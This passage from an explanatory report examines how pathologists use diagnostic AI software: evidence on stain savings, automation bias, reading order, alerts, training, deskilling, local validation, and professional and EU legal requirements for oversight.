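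The estimated saving was about €3,000, compared with €33,000 spent on stains. It couldn't have been much larger, because the rules required stains for the 129 of 154 stained specimens that had no metastases. Reading the H&E slides took 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, but the researchers timed only 27 readings, 23 of them by one pathologist.

Van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose a change that would save much more: no longer staining negative nodes in patients who haven't had treatment before surgery. They estimate savings of €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, and argue that the risk is small because the app missed only one of 24 micrometastases (deposits under 2 mm), in a burned area where the cells weren't recognisable. But pathologists using the app missed two of ten micrometastases, including the one it had outlined in yellow and orange, and staining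 revealed both. The safety of dropping the stain depends on what the pathologist and the app find together, and ten cases are far too few to measure that.

A second Utrecht trial tested Paige Prostate on biopsies from 82 patients. In *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report a 45% lower risk of using stains per patient with detected cancer, and a saving of €1,700 at €50 per stain. However, pathologists without AI read the H&E slides together with stains, while those with AI ordered stains only when they needed them or saw no cancer. Some of the saving may therefore come from the change in ordering, which a laboratory could make without buying software. The median reading time was 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

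In Articulate Pro, the share of cases with stains fell at all three hospitals after pathologists began using AI throughout their reading, from 39% to 24%, from 26% to 14% and from 40% to 21%. Second opinions fell from 8.3% to 5.7% at the one hospital with usable data, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The average time to a report fell by 30 hours at one hospital and didn't change significantly at the other two. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the departments could have contributed. Some of the researchers also worked for Paige.

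Using fewer stains is an improvement only if the skipped ones were unnecessary. The proportion of benign and suspicious diagnoses didn't change significantly in Articulate Pro, which is reassuring, but nobody stained the skipped cases to look for missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* offers better evidence because it used only difficult biopsies that pathologists had already stained. The software could have avoided 44%, 42% and 21% of the staining in three groups of patients without missing a cancer. That test was retrospective, though, and the range suggests that one laboratory can't assume it would save as much as another.

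### Recording and reporting a disagreement

When a pathologist overrules the software, the laboratory needs a record that someone else can check. Saraf and colleagues recommend recording the model version, the scanner and staining conditions, the quality check, the AI result, the final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI result, and the reason for accepting or rejecting that result. There is not yet evidence that keeping these records improves care.

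For the prostate case, an entry might read: "AI result: not suspicious. First reading: three atypical glands, left apex. Stain: no basal cells. Final diagnosis: adenocarcinoma. AI result rejected because of appearance and stain." An entry containing only "disagree with AI" would not help anyone find out why the software failed.

The laboratory should also record the cases where the pathologist accepted the result. A log of overruled results can show how often pathologists were right to disagree, but not how often they followed a wrong result. If pathologists record their first reading before the AI result appears, as in the second-read phase of Articulate Pro, the laboratory can see which diagnoses changed. It can then look for patterns, such as a run of false alarms after a new scanner arrives.

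The patient's report should give the clinician the diagnosis, the evidence for it and any uncertainty that affects treatment. If a stain has settled a disagreement between the pathologist and the software, the report usually doesn't need to describe what the software got wrong. If the question is still open, the report should include what remains uncertain and what could resolve it, for example: "Small focus of atypical glands, suspicious for carcinoma but not diagnostic. Stains inconclusive. Consider repeat biopsy." The pathologist shouldn't cite the software's confidence score to make the diagnosis sound more certain than the tissue supports.

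It makes sense for the pathologist to mention a disagreement with the AI when the clinician has already seen the AI result or when treatment might depend on it. If the pathologist discovers an error after signing the report, the laboratory should issue a corrected report, and the pathologist should phone the clinician if the correction could affect treatment.

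## Reading routines and training

A pathologist who knows how to check an AI result may still skip the check at the end of a long list of cases. Laboratories can make this less likely by changing when the result appears, what pathologists must enter on screen and how staff train. Experts recommend many such safeguards, but researchers have tested only a few, mostly outside pathology.

### Reading the slide before seeing the result

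If the viewer hides the AI result until the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis, the result can't influence the first reading. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends this order but calls it only a plausible strategy. (Casu is chief medical officer of Elea, a company that develops AI software for pathology.)

The evidence that it matters when readers see the AI output comes from other areas of medicine. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites work on older mammography software in which radiologists were faster but less sensitive when the software's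 marks were on the screen from the start than when they read without it.

Reading a case before seeing the AI's opinion doesn't fully protect the final diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and some still gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Seeing the AI's opinion first isn't always harmful. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

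Recording an opinion may also make people defend it, which could be why the pathologists in Leiby and colleagues' immunohistochemistry study rejected so many correct suggestions. All the pathologists scored the images before seeing the AI's scores, so it's unclear how much the order contributed.

The main drawback of reading unaided first is the extra time. In the lung trial by Guo and colleagues, the median reading was 19 seconds shorter with AI. A pathologist who always read unaided first would lose that saving, which is 19 minutes over 60 cases, and would also need time to compare the two answers. A laboratory could limit the extra time by hiding the AI result only for tasks where anchoring is a particular worry, such as estimating tumour-cell percentages.

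Using the software as a second reader has the same advantage, because the pathologist searches the slide before seeing what the software marked. But a pathologist who expects a second reading may be less careful. For example, one pathologist in the Articulate Pro prostate study planned to skip a stain because the AI result was still to come.

A second reader also catches an error only if the two readers disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes this point about retinal photographs, where an arbitrator can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. In the lung trial, pathologists reading alone were also wrong in 86 of the 120 readings where the model was wrong. When the task had only two possible answers, they had chosen the same wrong answer as the model, so comparing the two opinions would not have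 revealed the error.

### Warnings and required reasons

The less experienced pathologists in the larynx trial overlooked low confidence scores, so Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert when the score is low, though they didn't test one. An alert would make pathologists pause where the model is most likely to be wrong, but those who see dozens a day may start dismissing them without reading.

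In the lung trial, an alert on the 242 lowest-confidence cases would have covered all the model's errors, but it would have interrupted pathologists on 37% of cases, and only one alert in 16 would have been for a wrong result. Even on these cases, the model was more accurate than the pathologists using it, so an alert that only made them more sceptical could have added errors. An alert that prompted them to order a stain would probably have been more useful.

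Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial registry entry, describes one way to test such warnings. Physicians evaluate six written cases with advice from a language model, some of it wrong. One group also sees the model's usual accuracy and a colour that indicates its confidence in each case. Because that group sees both signals, the trial can't separate their effects. A pathology version would also have to count the correct results that people rejected because of the warning.

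Another proposal is to make pathologists give a reason for accepting or overruling a result. Amal Asar, a consultant histopathologist in England, includes prompts for these reasons among the safeguards in *Can We Keep Diagnostic Autonomy in an AI World?* (The Pathologist, 2026). Sánchez reports similar advice from a medical ethicist, that clinicians should be able to give a reason for their decision other than that the system produced the result. Having to write a reason such as "no basal cells on stain" might lead a pathologist to notice that nobody has ordered the stain.

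Requiring written reasons could backfire if the software requires them only when the pathologist overrules it, because accepting the result then becomes easier. Writing a reason for every result would take almost 17 minutes a day, assuming 100 results at ten seconds each, and many entries would probably contain little more than "agree". A laboratory could ask for a reason for every disagreement and for a random sample of acceptances. These are expert suggestions, and neither Asar nor Sánchez offers a trial showing that written reasons reduce errors.

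### Explanations and attitudes towards AI

Two other ideas are to explain each result and to make people more critical of AI before they start. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested both with 92 radiologists, who each assigned BI-RADS categories to both breasts on 15 mammograms. The participants believed they were using a real AI system, but the researchers had written its suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Each suggestion stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button.

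In the first experiment, one group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second group also saw a heat map, and a third saw the heat map and a chart of how features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly affected the result. In the second experiment, everyone saw all three. Before starting, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, a third watched one about both, and a fourth watched no video.

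Neither approach significantly affected the radiologists' errors. Across all groups, 78% of decisions were right when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. These figures come from different images, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the suggestions. When radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right only 30% of the time.

The study was small for the number of things it compared. Each of the seven groups had about 13 people, who each saw eight wrong suggestions, for a total of roughly 105 decisions per group. The margin of error on a difference between two groups would be roughly 12 percentage points or more, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It was also a weak test of the chart, which participants opened for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. But they opened the heat map in 83% of cases where they had one, so lack of use doesn't explain why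 it failed to help. The short video about the pitfalls of AI was much less than a course and gave the radiologists no practice at finding errors.

### Practice on results that are known to be wrong

Casu recommends exercises in which the AI is demonstrably wrong, so that pathologists learn where scepticism is most useful. A laboratory could build such a set from archived cases with a secure final diagnosis, mixing the software's errors with its correct results. Without the correct results, a pathologist who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

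Planting errors in live work would test people under more realistic conditions, but a false result could reach a patient's report. A separate practice set avoids that danger, though participants will probably look harder than usual because they know it contains mistakes.

The score is also an imprecise measure of one person's skill. If a pathologist catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%, so the exercise is better for teaching than for ranking colleagues. Going through the missed cases together would be most useful, to work out whether the pathologist stopped searching, anchored on the AI result or found the tissue hard to interpret, since each problem needs a different remedy.

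Casu writes that pathologists trained specifically in how AI fails are better equipped to scrutinise it, but cites no trial showing this.

### Testing and monitoring the software locally

Local validation means running the software on the laboratory's own slides, with known diagnoses, before anyone relies on it. The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends validating the scanner and the AI separately. In *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), Nathan Silberman explains that if a laboratory tests only the combination, it can't tell whether a poor result comes from the images or from the algorithm.

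Under the guidance, a laboratory can run a concordance study instead of a full new validation for every scanner. The study checks whether the program gives consistent results across scanners. This takes much less work, but agreement between scanners doesn't prove that the results are right.

The size of the test matters too. Suppose a program misses 10% of the cancers in a particular laboratory. If the laboratory tests it on 20 cancers, there is a 12% chance that it will find them all. With 60 cancers, the chance of finding them all falls to 0.2%. Rare subtypes are harder to test, since a laboratory may not have 20 examples of one.

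*Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* recommends giving users a fact sheet that lists the tool's intended use, its performance across patient groups, its known limits and the criteria for stopping its use. The stopping criteria are particularly useful if the laboratory sets them in advance, because a program is harder to withdraw once people depend on it.

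Once the software is in use, the laboratory can track how often people disagree with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, examined more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted almost all of them.

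The falling rate could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good program, or that they had stopped checking it. They were also busier, since the average number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the true diagnoses, which are hard to get. When radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the AI hadn't flagged, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no embolism according to both the radiologists and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but some clots may also have dissolved before the follow-up scan.

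A pathology laboratory could do better in some respects because it keeps the tissue. A colleague can re-read a random sample of cases blind, including those where the pathologist and the software agreed, so that the laboratory can estimate how often both were wrong.

### What pathologists need to learn

The most detailed proposal for training comes from Vos, Hebeda and colleagues (2025), in *Making Pathologists Ready for the New Artificial Intelligence Era*. They found that pathology training programmes included little about AI. The Dutch national programme mentioned it only briefly as a new development, and recommendations from the College of American Pathologists in 2017 didn't mention it specifically.

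Vos and colleagues propose adding an "entrustable professional activity", which is a task that a trainee may perform without supervision after showing enough competence. They call it "using AI in diagnostic pathology practice" and list eight areas of competence. The exercises beside them here are examples of how a course could teach each one:

| Competence | Possible exercise |
|---|---|
| How developers build and validate models | Find the training slides, labels and test set behind a published accuracy figure |
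| Basic informatics | Follow a slide from barcode to viewer and identify where a result could attach to the wrong patient |
| What AI can be used for | Compare a tool that marks a suspicious spot with one that predicts a mutation |
| Critical assessment of a tool | Recalculate its predictive values for the laboratory's own patients |
| Interpretation for an individual patient | Read a lymph node with lymphoma beside the output of a program that detects only carcinoma |
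| Personal strengths and limits when working with AI | Read cases with and without AI and compare one's own errors |
| Including AI results in reports | Write a report when the pathologist and the software disagree |
| Recognising legal and ethical issues | Decide when a new tool changes who is responsible and whom to consult |

The lymphoma example is from Vos and colleagues. A pathologist who understands it knows that "no metastasis" doesn't mean "normal node".

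For assessment, they suggest that trainees present a case where a pathologist and the AI disagreed, critically appraise a topic in AI, write an evaluation of a product, or work with AI under observation. The disagreement case and the observed work seem closest to the skill of judging a result, because a trainee who can explain automation bias could still follow a wrong suggestion.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes another format that a pathology course could borrow. Second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. They also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. A teacher can compare that rating with how much the ranking changed to show students whether they notice being influenced.

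Vos and colleagues based their list of competences on published literature, much of it from radiology, and didn't test whether trainees who have them make fewer errors. They acknowledge that teaching the new material leaves less time for the rest of the curriculum, so they want the Netherlands either to reconsider its plans to shorten pathology training or to let trainees specialise earlier.

### Whether teaching reduces errors

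Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude from the larynx trial that a tutorial and a written guide aren't enough for less experienced pathologists. That seems right, but every participant received both, so the trial can't show whether the instruction helped a little or not at all. The researchers decided against retesting participants on the same slides after feedback, because participants might have remembered the difficult ones. They recommend following pathologists from early training into their first years of practice.

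The closest randomised trial outside pathology has the same gap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to Sánchez, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of them, the model's advice contained serious errors in three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others.

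Wrong advice still influenced the physicians after 20 hours of training. Untrained physicians might have done even worse, but the trial had none for comparison. To find out whether teaching works, researchers would have to randomly assign pathologists to take a course or wait for it, then test both groups on a mixture of correct and incorrect AI results. They would need to count both the incorrect results that pathologists accepted and the correct ones they rejected, because a course that only made pathologists more suspicious would reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second.

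The kind of teaching may also matter. In the prostate grading study by Meyer and colleagues, general information about the program made no significant difference. In the skin study by Ventura and colleagues, a demonstration of how the program could fail helped members of the public. This is weak evidence for preferring demonstrations of failure to general lectures, because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and measures.

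Pathologists' confidence isn't a good substitute for testing them. Browning and colleagues surveyed the participants at the end of Articulate Pro. The eight who replied had each reported at least 50 prostate biopsies with the AI, and all felt confident using it, but two disagreed that its output on the Gleason score was easy to interpret.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects diagnoses made with the software. Deskilling (loss of skill) would also affect diagnoses made without it, for example when the scanner breaks down. Deskilling would weaken the check on the software too, because a pathologist who has become worse at recognising cancer will catch fewer of the cancers the software misses.

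The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect polyps. In colonoscopies done without the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before it was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

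The drop was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the study wasn't randomised. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI might have differed between the two periods, and detection rates can vary with the season or the workload. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Even if the software caused the drop, the endoscopists may have searched less attentively after getting used to having help, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. A few weeks without the software might reverse that.

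Casu goes further and writes that researchers have documented deskilling in radiology, colonoscopy and computational pathology. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence only in the Polish study. That search wasn't exhaustive and excluded preprints, but the claim about pathology needs more support than Casu gives it. Most pathology experiments on AI compare two sessions a few weeks apart. To measure deskilling, researchers would have to test how well pathologists work without AI, once before they start using it and again after months or years of routine use.

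In an international survey that Vos and colleagues cite, 26% of pathologists expected AI to erode their skills, 21% expected it to improve them and 34% expected no effect.

#### Trainees who see the answer first

Experienced pathologists who rely on AI can lose skills that trainees using it may never acquire. Trainees learn to recognise a disease by examining many slides, committing to a diagnosis and finding out whether they were right. If the software has already marked the tumour, the trainee can agree without working out what makes the cells malignant.

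Giving software only the easy cases doesn't avoid this problem. Vos and colleagues give the example of software that detects and reports basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that is usually simple to diagnose. Trainees would still need to see many of these tumours to learn to distinguish them from melanoma, Merkel cell carcinoma and tumours of the sweat glands and hair follicles. The software could miss or mislabel those other tumours, and only someone who knows the full range of ways basal cell carcinoma can look would notice.

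Asar would introduce AI-supported diagnosis from about the fourth year of training, when trainees should be able to work independently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, gives this some support. Deliberately wrong risk estimates reduced the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%. Diagnostic accuracy declined significantly among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced ones. The study didn't follow residents over time, so it can't show that starting later makes them better at using AI.

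Starting late, however, would give trainees less supervised practice with the software before they become consultants. A compromise is to let junior trainees see the AI result only after they have written down a diagnosis. They would then get quick feedback on every case, which busy consultants often can't provide. A supervisor would still need to review cases where the trainee and the software disagree, or the trainee might learn the software's mistakes.

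For qualified pathologists, Asar suggests regular sessions without AI, internal and external quality tests, and a minimum number of hours at the microscope each year. The sessions without AI may maintain skill, but they are a poor way to measure whether one person is losing it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a laboratory would need about 680 readings made without AI before the fall and 680 after. A department could collect that many by pooling everyone's readings, but one pathologist reading 20 such cases a month would need almost three years for each set of 680.

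### What professional bodies and the law ask for

The Royal College of Pathologists wants built-in training on how to develop, test and use AI, in protected time that doesn't take pathologists away from clinical work. It also wants local verification before a British hospital uses a product, and monitoring afterwards. One reason is that manufacturers funded or wrote most of the public validation studies behind the approved products on the British register, and only 15% included data from patients in the UK.

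These are mainly requests to the government and regulators, so they don't yet give a pathologist much to rely on. The same is true of the college's response to the British medical device regulator, summarised in Pathology in Practice's *RCPath calls for improved regulation of AI in pathology*. The college asked for continuing oversight of products in use and a clear division of liability between manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians.

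Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A doctor could in principle face a claim for following a wrong AI recommendation or for ignoring a right one, which is another reason to record the evidence behind the decision.

The Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia published guidelines in January 2025 that include a checklist for AI tools (Fletcher, 2025, *Pathologists’ guide to artificial intelligence*). The guidelines' stated purpose is to reduce clinical risk.

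The Digital Pathology Association's more technical 2026 statement calls for separate validation of scanners and software, minimum standards of sample quality, checks that catch technical faults before they affect a result, and evidence in proportion to the risk. A program that reaches a diagnosis by itself needs stronger evidence than one that highlights an area for review. Silberman adds that clinicians sometimes use AI for purposes that nobody has validated, so the institution needs safeguards against this.

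#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with both training and automation bias. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. These measures must take account of what staff already know and the setting in which they use the system, but the article doesn't prescribe a course or an exam.

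Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, decide to disregard it, and remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include AI that is a medical device or diagnostic test, if European law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Under Article 26, the hospital or laboratory using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

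Under the 2024 text, these high-risk rules apply to medical products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. It also proposed replacing the literacy duty on organisations with a duty on the Commission and governments to encourage training. A European laboratory therefore has to check the current law, not just the 2024 text.

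The requirement to be aware of automation bias is sensible but modest. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training in AI and still reasoned worse when the AI gave them wrong advice. Article 14's design requirements may do more good if they lead manufacturers to build products whose results a pathologist can easily check and reject.

### How much to expect of the individual

All this arguably asks too much of pathologists, because wrong results are rare in a good program and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. Suppose a pathologist sees 50 results a day, one of them wrong, and catches 60% of the errors. In a year of 220 working days, the pathologist would miss 88 errors. If the laboratory halved the software's error rate, for example by fixing a scanner problem, the pathologist would miss only 44. To achieve the same by vigilance alone, the pathologist would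 have to catch 80% of the errors, and would probably reject more correct results as well.

Some failures are also invisible to anyone who sees one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could see that an individual alert was wrong, but they had no way of seeing when the program had failed to alert them or of working out how often its alerts were false.

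Software design can also make AI results easier to check. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* argues that software should point to a place on the slide that the pathologist can inspect quickly, because a bare "71% probability of cancer" is much harder to verify. Marking locations helps pathologists catch false alarms, but it doesn't help them find a lesion that the software hasn't marked or verify a predicted mutation that has no visible location.

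Vos and colleagues defend training against this argument. They think that people who rely on responsible design are too optimistic about how far technology can steer what doctors do, and that holding companies liable helps only after something has gone wrong. They present training as a supplement to both measures.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because they haven't compared training with better design. Heat maps, a design measure, made no significant difference in the mammography study. But the work can still be divided by who can see each problem. A laboratory can use hundreds of cases to detect a shifted threshold, a bad scanner or a rising rate of missed disease, problems that even a careful pathologist can't reliably detect from one slide. The pathologist is better placed to notice that the node came from the wrong station, that the program has no category for the lesion,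 or that a "normal" biopsy doesn't explain the patient's diarrhoea.
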